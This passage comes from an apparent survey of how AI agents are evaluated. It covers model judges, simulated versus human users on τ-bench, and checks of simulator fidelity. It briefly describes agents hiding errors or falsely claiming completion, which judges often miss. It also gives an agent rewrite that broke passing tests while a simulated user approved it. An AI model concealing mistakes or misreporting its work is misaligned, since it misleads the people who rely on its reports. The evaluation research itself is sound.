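Code can compare calendars, but deciding whether an agent has admitted an error usually takes a model that reads the conversation. These model judges are consistent but not necessarily right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that on τ²-bench, judges agreed with themselves 98.2% of the time and with the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so the 56.2% doesn't measure the judges' accuracy.

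LLM judges agree well with people when they have a specific list to check. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 applied detailed rubrics to runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 tasks, and its answers matched a human's on 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge a list of subgoals and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though these values are slightly inflated because ambiguous cases counted as agreement. Agreement is weaker on broader questions. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT-5.1 rated the quality of conversations higher than people did and was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

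High overall agreement can hide the failures that matter most for recovery. If agents conceal an error in 5% of runs, a judge that never detects this will still agree with people 95% of the time. A correct outcome also seems to make faults harder to spot. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites Mohammadi (2026), in which judges found only 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct. The silent run is one such case. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites evidence that judges also struggle to catch false claims of completion.

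UserSWE has a second model check each verdict before it takes effect. The reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the judge's decisions, but some rewrites changed the simulated user's next message rather than the verdict. GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 62.4% of Claude Opus 5's decisions, while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Each model reviewed only the other's work, so the rates may differ because GPT-5.6-Sol was the stricter reviewer or because Claude Opus 5 was the less careful judge.

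Researchers can also correct for a judge's known mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies the faults that judges miss in deployed transaction agents, recommends doing this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

true fault rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound runs that it passes. If a judge with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 97% flags 12% of runs for hiding an error, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.45 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.09/0.42, or about 21%. This estimate depends on accurate values for both rates, which may differ between agents if some hide their errors better than others.

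To measure those rates, researchers need runs whose faults they already know. *trajectory-judge* creates them by planting faults in clean runs. The same method would work for error disclosure. Researchers could take a conversation in which the agent admits its mistake, delete the admission, and have the judge grade both versions. A judge that passes both has overlooked the missing admission, while failing both means that something else led it to fail the original.

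## Simulated users compared with people

In the tests described so far, a program played the user. Two studies of τ-bench had people play the customer instead. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers make the agent look better than it is with people. But Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers overestimate the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on the hardest.

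Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read the customer's hidden instruction in a side panel and chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. The same agent then served 31 simulated customers, of which 27 were general-purpose models and four were models trained to imitate people.

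GPT-5 screened the participants' conversations, and the researchers kept only those where it judged that the participant had played the part properly. A researcher also labelled 51 conversations, and GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had labelled good. The screen may have removed some people who were merely curt or confused. If so, the remaining participants are more cooperative than people in general, and the gap between people and simulators is larger than the study found.

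Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks but far more people per task. They first ran the retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate, from zero to five successes in five runs. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks with the GPT-4o agent. The participants were in nine groups defined by country, age and dialect. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and the ninth had 22.

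### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measure simulator fidelity with a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores that each range from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for three of the simulators. The scores for people come from comparing the groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
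| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
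| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Newer and more capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The first four parts use counts of particular habits, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a habit has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

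100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

About 29% of people's messages were that short, but only 1% of GPT-4o's were, which gives a score of 2/30, or about 7 out of 100. When a habit is rare, the formula can give a low score for a small difference. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so GPT-5-mini would score 0.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, but it matched people's success rates as closely as the groups of participants matched one another. A simulator can therefore be useful for estimating success rates even if it talks nothing like a customer. For a test of recovery, the scores for clarification and error reaction matter more than the average.

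### What the differences mean for recovery

Simulated customers are more polite than people and write in fuller sentences. A word such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 15% of people's. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar gap, 39% compared with 20%, and their simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often as people.

The amount of information in each message matters more. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". This led to an authentication error, so the participant tried a username, and later wrote "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, volunteered that it didn't remember the order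 number, and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues measure front-loading by the share of a user's words in the first two messages. On the 50-task subset, this share was 32% for people and 43% for GPT-5-mini. The measure doesn't show whether front-loading shortens conversations or short conversations only look front-loaded, because a three-turn conversation will have most of its words in the first two turns however the user reveals the information. Even so, a customer who reveals everything at the start gives the agent no chance to show that it would have asked for it.

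A simulated user who seldom objects also gives the agent fewer chances to show whether it can act on a correction. In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human participant told the agent so, refused to confirm the changes it proposed and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised for not knowing which booking was the right one. It also told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a booking the agent had just described as a trip from Seattle to Dallas, which the agent did.

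The evidence that simulated users object too little is weaker than the evidence about style. The error-reaction score counts words anywhere in the conversation, not only after the agent makes an error. The counts also differ between models. GPT-4o changed its approach, with phrases such as "let's try", in 19% of its messages, compared with 8% for people. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini did so less often than people (8% against 12%) and used words of frustration exactly as often as they did.

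Some simulators also express too much doubt. When playing the user, GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instruction was clear. An agent might respond with questions that a real customer would find pointless, and it would score higher on the test for asking them.

### How much simulators change the success rate

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", but the difference in success rate varies greatly between simulators.

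Both studies compare success rates by means of a calibration error. They sort the tasks into groups of similar difficulty and average the gaps between simulated users and people:

calibration error = Σ w_b × |s_b − h_b|

Here s_b is the agent's success rate with simulated users on group b, h_b is its success rate with people, and w_b is the group's share of the total. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks with simulated users and 80% with people, and on 20% of the hard tasks with simulated users and 30% with people. Both averages are 55%, but the calibration error is 10 points because the two gaps don't cancel.

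For the same reason, the overall gap between simulated users and people can't exceed the calibration error. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, so it can't have raised the agent's success rate by more than that. More than half of the general-purpose simulators had an error of 12.3 points or less. Some error is unavoidable with so few conversations per task, since even the groups of participants differed by 8.1 points.

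Calibration compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if, within a group of tasks, the agent fails on different ones than it does with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reuses 483 of the human conversations for a stricter test, which checks whether a simulator reproduces each success or failure and whether the same party caused each failure.

Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 15.1 points for participants in the United States. Their agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with these participants, compared with 50% with simulated users. The simulated average was 50% because they chose three tasks at each success rate. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs.

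### How much comes from sorting the tasks

Part of this pattern would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the results of only five runs, so a task can end up at the bottom partly through bad luck. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. In new runs, the agent will tend to do better on the tasks at the bottom and worse on those at the top, an effect called regression to the mean.

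The size of the effect depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task that succeeded in k of five runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7. The table shows what would happen if the same simulator attempted the tasks again.

| Success in the first five runs | Expected success in new runs | Apparent error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14 |
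| 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 100% | 86% | 14 |

At the hardest level, the success rate with the simulator was 0%, so the rate with people could only be the same or higher. Regression to the mean would account for about 14 points of the 31-point gap. The rest may be a real difference. A single model playing the customer may make the same mistake in every run, whereas people phrase a request in many ways, some of which may work. But the level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

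Regression explains very little of the overestimate on moderate tasks. It predicts a drop from 60% to about 57%, but the actual figure was 39%. The gap is based on three tasks and is one of the two largest of the six, so it probably overstates the typical difference.

The average apparent error in the table is 8.6 points, even though both sets of runs come from the same simulator. Allowing for chance in the choice of three tasks per level raises it to roughly 11. Much of a calibration error of 15.1 could therefore be due to chance rather than to a difference between people and simulators.

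The same problem affects a follow-up experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly and reran the tasks. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The researchers conclude that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt, but with true rates spread as above, about 11 tasks would move even if the prompt stayed the same.

Setting regression aside, the two studies mostly agree. If the six levels carry about equal weight, the overall figures for the United States imply that the agent did about as well with people as with simulated users, or worse, at every level except the hardest. The average inflation was only about five points with GPT-4o as the simulated customer, but GPT-4o is not especially easy for the agent to serve. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the customer's model, the agent's success rate varied by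 nine points. It was 67.8% with GPT-4o, near the bottom of the range, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, in the middle, and highest with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing people with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have shown more inflation, though that model may have seen the tasks in its training data.

Regression is less of a problem for Zhou and colleagues because they define a task's difficulty as its average success rate across all 31 simulators. Their study is better evidence of how large the inflation is, while the study by Seshadri and colleagues is more useful for understanding differences between people.

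### Dialect, age and country

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the agent's success rate and the calibration error for each group.

| Participants | Age | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
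| United States, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| United States, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap grows with age, from 8 percentage points to 19, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

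The simulated success rate of 50% was therefore almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. The calibration error for the first group, 11.7 points across all ages, is close to what sorting and chance alone would produce, while the error for AAVE speakers, 20.3 points, is well above that level. How much a simulator overestimates an agent's success depends on which users it is meant to represent, and an average over all users can hide a large error for some of them.

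The cause of the gap is uncertain because race and dialect varied together, and the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. One clue is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39% of its conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25% for speakers of Standard American English. A clarifying question could have prevented some of these errors. Yet the agent asked questions at about the same rate with both groups (56% to 57% of its turns), even though it misunderstood AAVE speakers more often.

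### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and the user alone for 40%. With people, those shares were 24% and 62%. Two tests could therefore give the same success rate while exposing different weaknesses.

The participants' errors make both studies harder to interpret. They were playing a part and could misread their instructions, a source of error that real customers don't have. But real customers may have a less exact idea of what they want, and they have more reason to object when something goes wrong because their own money is at stake. The studies can't show which of these effects is larger.

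Failures caused by users deserve separate attention when evaluating recovery. When a human participant gives the wrong order number or forgets a condition, an agent may be able to catch the mistake by reading back the details before it acts. Simulated customers make fewer such mistakes, so they test this ability less often.

### Better prompts and trained simulators

Zhou and colleagues tried prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person when it simulated users on the subset of 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, and front-loading fell from 43% to 38%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and frustration became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration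 error rose from 18 points to 29.

Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Telling the simulator that it was a person with a local name in Mumbai reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Some of these changes may again be due to chance, because they re-sorted the tasks each time.

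In the March study, the four models trained to imitate people had indexes between 46.9 and 67.2, no better than the general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it put almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow a complicated role. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulated user is realistically difficult, because the model may just be failing to follow its role.

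Later models have done better. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from the lead researchers of the March study, describes Osim-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources. Osim-8B scored 93.2 for error reaction on τ-bench, almost the same as the 93.5 for people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added conversations in which users had recorded their thoughts. They also trained their model to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as gradually changing a requirement or failing to answer a clarifying question.

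The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS model scored 80.2 and Osim-8B scored 80.4 on a version of the index without the survey ratings, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. Without the practice in awkward behaviours, MIMESIS scored 73.9. Training therefore seems to work where prompting failed, though the best models still score more than ten points below people. MIMESIS scored 75.8 and Osim-8B 77.1 on clarification, which matters most for unclear instructions, compared with 88.0 for people.

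Phan and colleagues also report a calibration error of 6.9 points for MIMESIS, lower than the 8.1 points between groups of people, but this result may be unreliable. They write that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but the March study reports the same figure for a GPT-5.2 agent, and their other scores for people also match that study. If they reused the March conversations, they compared a newer agent serving simulated users with an older agent serving people. A low calibration error would then mean that MIMESIS was difficult enough to cancel out the newer agent's advantage. For the same reason, their success rates of 82% to 84% with leading general-purpose simulators may overstate how easy those simulators are.

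### Whether simulators can still rank agents

A developer who only wants to choose between two agents may not need accurate success rates. If a simulator adds ten points to every agent's score, the better agent still comes first. Zhou and colleagues accept a version of this argument and recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people attempt a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Neither their study nor the one by Seshadri and colleagues can test whether simulated users rank agents as people would, because each had people talk to only one agent.

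Simulators often agree with one another. Phan and colleagues trained the same small agent in three ways and tested each version with nine simulated users. Average scores varied with the user, but the three versions ranked in the same order with all nine. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of one simulator, but it can't rule out a fault that all nine share, such as a reluctance to object.

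*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to make web apps, games, designs and automated workflows, and had six simulators replay the users' parts with nine agents. They ranked the agents by how often the simulated users accepted or objected to their work, and compared this ranking with one from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

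Kendall's τ measures agreement between the rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings. The best simulator at this task, a GPT-5-mini user from an earlier benchmark called SimulatorArena, scored 0.67. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so it ordered 30 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, or 26 pairs right and 10 wrong, although its behaviour was closer to that of real users overall. The same model labelled the reactions in the real and simulated sessions, so any bias it has towards certain agents could inflate the agreement.

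These results support using simulators to find large differences between agents, but not to choose between two agents with similar scores. The case for simulators is weakest where the agents differ in how they recover, because front-loading helps an agent that never asks questions more than one that does. Uncritical approval has a similar effect. In one pair of replays, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and the other only supplied text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

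Some simulated users do part of the agent's work. In one real session, a user with a faulty screen overlay complained that it was "just like not updating". In the replay, the simulated user named the faulty calls in the code and told the agent how to fix them. An agent that gets such a message doesn't have to find the cause of its own error.

The people in these sessions wanted the work for themselves, which is an advantage over both τ-bench studies. But the simulated users were replaying someone else's conversation with a different agent, so the comparison is less exact than having people and simulators attempt the same tasks. Coding and web benchmarks still lack a study that does this. The τ-bench studies also can't show how people and simulated users differ when a request has two valid readings and the agent picks the wrong one, because the benchmark's tasks exclude that kind of ambiguity.

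## Checking whether a simulator is fit for use

A simulated user serves little purpose if every benchmark run still needs people, so benchmark builders need other ways to check their simulator. They can test whether it follows its instructions, whether it resembles the people it represents, and whether it leads to the right conclusions about agents.

A simulated user can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the meeting example, suppose the hidden instruction is to mention the 2 p.m. limit only if the agent asks about times. A simulated user that mentions it at the start breaks the instruction, but many real people would do the same. If every agent under test would have asked about times anyway, the early mention doesn't change which agent ranks first.

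A simulator that is harder to tell from a person can be worse at predicting how often an agent succeeds with people. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller had GPT 5.4 Mini play customers in τ²-bench, once with the benchmark's plain instructions and once with an added character description. A model judge could easily tell the plain version from a person but had trouble with the character version. Yet the agent's success rate with the plain version was 9 points away from its rate with people, compared with 22 points for the character version.

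### Whether the user follows its instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) grades the simulated user instead of the agent. It uses 375 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench's four domains. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for the user, each tied to an exact passage in the user's instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the user.

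The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the user met every criterion. This is a strict standard. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a user with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, would score only about 75%.

Seven models played the user, and GPT-5.5 was always the agent. The table gives percentages.

| Simulated user | Agent success, all domains | User fidelity, all domains | Agent success, telecom | User fidelity, telecom |
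|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | 96.5 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | 89.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | 94.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | 89.5 | 32.5 |

Changing the simulated user changed the same agent's average success by 15.2 points. The agent's success also didn't reliably indicate how well the simulated user followed its instructions. In telecom tasks, the agent succeeded equally often whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the user, although Sonnet broke its instructions about twice as often.

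Across all domains, simulated users broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations. Roughly two thirds of these conversations were in telecom. The reported rates imply that users broke an instruction in about 43% of telecom successes and 13% of the others.

The most common breach was giving information too early, with 480 cases. Every simulated user is instructed to wait until the agent asks, but one opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Users departed from their goal in only 134 cases, but this lowered the agent's success by about 52 points on average, so these breaches at least show up in the results. Early disclosure changed success by only about 4 points, and the direction varied.

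Early disclosure did reduce the agent's work in successful conversations, by an average of about one tool call and 0.25 questions. GPT-5.5 is a strong agent and would probably have asked for most of the information anyway. A weaker agent might benefit more from an over-talkative user, which could change the ranking, but an experiment with one agent can't test this.

The grader missed some breaches. In telecom, the software records what the user does on the mock phone. In 54 of 658 conversations, the user omitted an action that the reference solution required, yet the grader marked the user as meeting every criterion in 23 of these. The agent may have caused some of these omissions by not asking for the action. Still, builders should compare what a simulated user says it did with the software's records where these exist.

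### Checking each message before the agent sees it

Jain and Sandhu find breaches after a conversation has ended, while Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu try to prevent them in *SWE-DIVE*. Their simulated user first splits a coding task into smaller steps, and a second model, the validator, checks that the steps cover the task and add nothing irrelevant. The validator then checks that each message fits the original task, the planned steps and the user's assigned role, and that the agent can act on it. If a message fails, the validator explains why and the simulated user rewrites it, so the agent sees only approved messages.

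A simulated user's message can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the agent's work. In one run, a simulated user playing the "Vague Requester" asked whether a one-line fix covered every case. The agent responded with a large rewrite that broke 10 of 13 previously passing tests, and the user replied, "Looks fine to me." The reply suited the role, but a test of recovery needs a user, or at least a grader, that notices such damage.

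The evidence for the validator is thin. The pilot covers 11 tasks and doesn't compare runs with and without the validator. Brehme and colleagues also leave the comparison with real coding sessions to later work.

### Reproducing real successes and failures

A simulated user may follow its instructions and still produce different results from a person. For each of the 483 Carnegie Mellon conversations they reused, Kantharuban and Mueller have a simulated user attempt the same task with the same agent model, then compare the outcome with that of the original conversation.

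They also propose Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), a way to make simulated users more realistic. A trained model converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style. Another model turns those numbers into written directions, which go into the simulator's prompt along with examples from similar users. CUE can also generate new users who don't correspond to any recorded person.

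The table compares CUE with the plain instructions and with PPol, the method behind the lifelike version described earlier. A lower detectability score means the judge had more trouble telling the simulated user from a person. The last column is an F1 score for how well the agent's success or failure in each conversation with a simulated user matched its result in the same conversation with a person.

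| Model playing the user | Method | Detectability | Gap in success rate, in points | Match on individual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | Plain | 0.44 | 9 | 0.56 |
| | PPol | 0.09 | 22 | 0.51 |
| | CUE | 0.18 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Plain | 0.38 | 21 | 0.56 |
| | PPol | 0.17 | 34 | 0.42 |
| | CUE | 0.14 | 12 | 0.62 |

CUE made both models harder to detect without making the outcomes worse. With a third, weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the plain instructions matched people's outcomes better than CUE did.

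Even the best match, 0.62, is only a small improvement over chance. The agent succeeded in about 61% of the conversations with people, and a simulator that produced successes at random at that rate would score about 0.50. A perfect score is unrealistic because two people attempting the same task sometimes get different outcomes. The Carnegie Mellon study had several people attempt each task, so their agreement with one another would be a fairer target.

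Kantharuban and Mueller also compared who caused the failures. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the share of failures caused by the user differed from the human share by 67 percentage points under PPol, 12 under the plain instructions and 6 under CUE.

In these comparisons, CUE had access to the conversation it was meant to reproduce. Its training discourages it from passing on details of the task or outcome but can't rule this out, so the results don't show that it could predict a new conversation. Kantharuban and Mueller also had data from human conversations with only one agent and didn't test whether CUE ranks agents correctly.

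### Five levels of resemblance

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides resemblance into five levels. It compares simulated shoppers browsing recommended products with 64,729 real shopping sessions. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for the meeting example.

| Level | Check on a simulated shopper | Equivalent for the meeting request |
|---|---|---|
| L0: valid output | The shop's software can carry out the action | The reply is a usable message |
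| L1: single decisions | The shopper does what the real one did on the same page | The user gives the real user's answer to "Which Sam?" |
| L2: whole sessions | Sessions have realistic lengths and patterns of decisions | Details emerge at a realistic pace |
| L3: differences between users | Frequent and occasional buyers differ as they do in reality | Terse and talkative users differ as they do in reality |
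| L4: outcomes | Clicks, additions to the basket and endings occur at realistic rates | The agent succeeds as often as it does with people |

A simulator can pass the lowest level and fail the highest. RecAgent produced valid actions more than 98% of the time in single sessions, but its error in the click rate was the largest of nine simulators, at 0.62 compared with 0.003 for the smallest.

A simulator can also match an average but fail to predict the effect of a change. The shopping platform had run a live experiment comparing two ways of ranking products. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with simulated shoppers and divided the simulated difference in click rates by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1. Customer-R1 had the second-smallest click-rate error in single sessions but scored only 0.19. GPT-6-Luna overestimated the effect, scoring 2.15, and Zhao and colleagues' own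 simulator came closest to 1, at 0.71.

All eight simulators in this comparison gave the better ranking method the higher score, though for some the difference was close to zero. Because the comparison covered only one pair of methods, it is weak evidence that the simulators would usually rank methods correctly. But the small differences illustrate why a builder should check differences between agents directly, even if the average success rate looks right.

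### Ten deliberate faults

The measures used to check simulators can also be wrong. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such measures by giving simulated users ten known faults. Each faulty user replayed part of a real session with an agent, and a normal simulated user replayed the same session with the same agent. A suite of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one measure scored the faulty replays reliably lower than the normal ones.

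Four earlier suites were tried: those from SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and VISTA (a toolkit for building simulated users), and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index.

| Fault | What the simulated user does | Earlier suites that noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one chosen agent's errors | None |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Keeps complaining because the original agent did badly | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
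| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Early stop | Leaves after about half the real user's number of messages | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed goal | Steers the agent towards a similar but different result | VISTA |
| Lost constraints | Forgets the fixed requirements | SWE-Together |
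| Changed style | Writes much more formally or tersely, for example | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening request | SimulatorArena, VISTA |
| Technical help | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA detected five and the User-Sim Index detected none. Together, the four suites detected every fault except favouritism. The index had only one combined score that could reveal a fault, while the other suites had several measures each.

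A simulator can have a fault that one measure detects and still get a high overall score. SimulatorArena detected the approval of broken work only through a change in writing style. The combined scores of SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were all higher for the users who approved broken work than for the normal ones. A builder who chose the simulator with the highest combined score could therefore choose one that approves almost any work.

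Reading conversations may not catch these faults either. People who saw a normal and a faulty replay side by side identified the faulty one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right. Their accuracy was 53% for favouritism and 50% for front-loading. It was only 68% even for a change of language, so they may not have known what to look for.

### The three-level suite

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which detected all ten faults. Its ranking level checks whether simulated users' reactions rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. The population level compares groups of users by the kinds of messages they send, the length and style of those messages, how they respond to errors, and how much of the information they supply. The conversation level checks whether each simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

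They also used all three levels to score the six simulators from their comparison of agent rankings. Scores on each level range from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the cube root of the product of the three.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Conversation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
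| Their own, with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Their own, with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator scored highest on all three levels. The top two had almost the same overall score, but a builder who mainly wants to rank agents would choose SimulatorArena's. How closely a simulator resembled people as a group was a poor guide to how well it ranked agents, since the two simulators with the worst ranking scores tied for second on the population level.

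The perfect detection score deserves caution because the same researchers designed the faults and the suite. They based several faults on earlier research, which helps, but a fair test would use faults chosen by someone else. The margin on favouritism was also small. The fault lowered Kendall's τ by 0.04 on their ranking measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, and the margin of error around the second drop just reached zero. In a ranking of nine agents, swapping one neighbouring pair changes τ by about 0.06.

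A measure of resemblance to real people can give a faulty simulator a higher score, as happened with the early stop. The normal simulated users sent more messages than real people, so cutting their sessions short brought the length closer to the human average and raised the population score. The suite detected this fault only at the conversation level, where its best measure scored the normal replay higher in 56% of pairs. SWE-Together's best measure did so in 71%.

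It can also be unclear what a faithful simulated user would do when the agent behaves differently than in the original session. In one session, a real user accepted an agent's idea for a YouTube channel about alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose a channel about digital mysteries. The new suite marked this as a major change of goal, while VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks. But the real user had opened by asking for a topic, so choosing another one could be a reasonable response to a different conversation.

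A more practical limitation of the ranking level is that it requires a trustworthy ranking of the same agents for comparison. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues based theirs on the reactions of real users, but users can be satisfied with results that don't work. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 τ²-bench conversations. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. Someone who can open and try a finished app may judge it better than those raters could judge a conversation, but a builder should also check the work itself.

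### A procedure for benchmark builders

These studies suggest four steps, which a builder should complete before publishing a ranking.

1. Check the simulator's errors. Write criteria for each task, as Jain and Sandhu do, and plant a few known faults to see whether the grader catches them. Look for requirements the user never stated, which affected some failed runs in SWE-Interact, and for requirements the user never had. In one profile made by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, two speech programs that the original agent had chosen became the user's own demands. Report results both with and without the faulty runs, because a confusing agent may provoke more user errors and would benefit if those runs disappeared.

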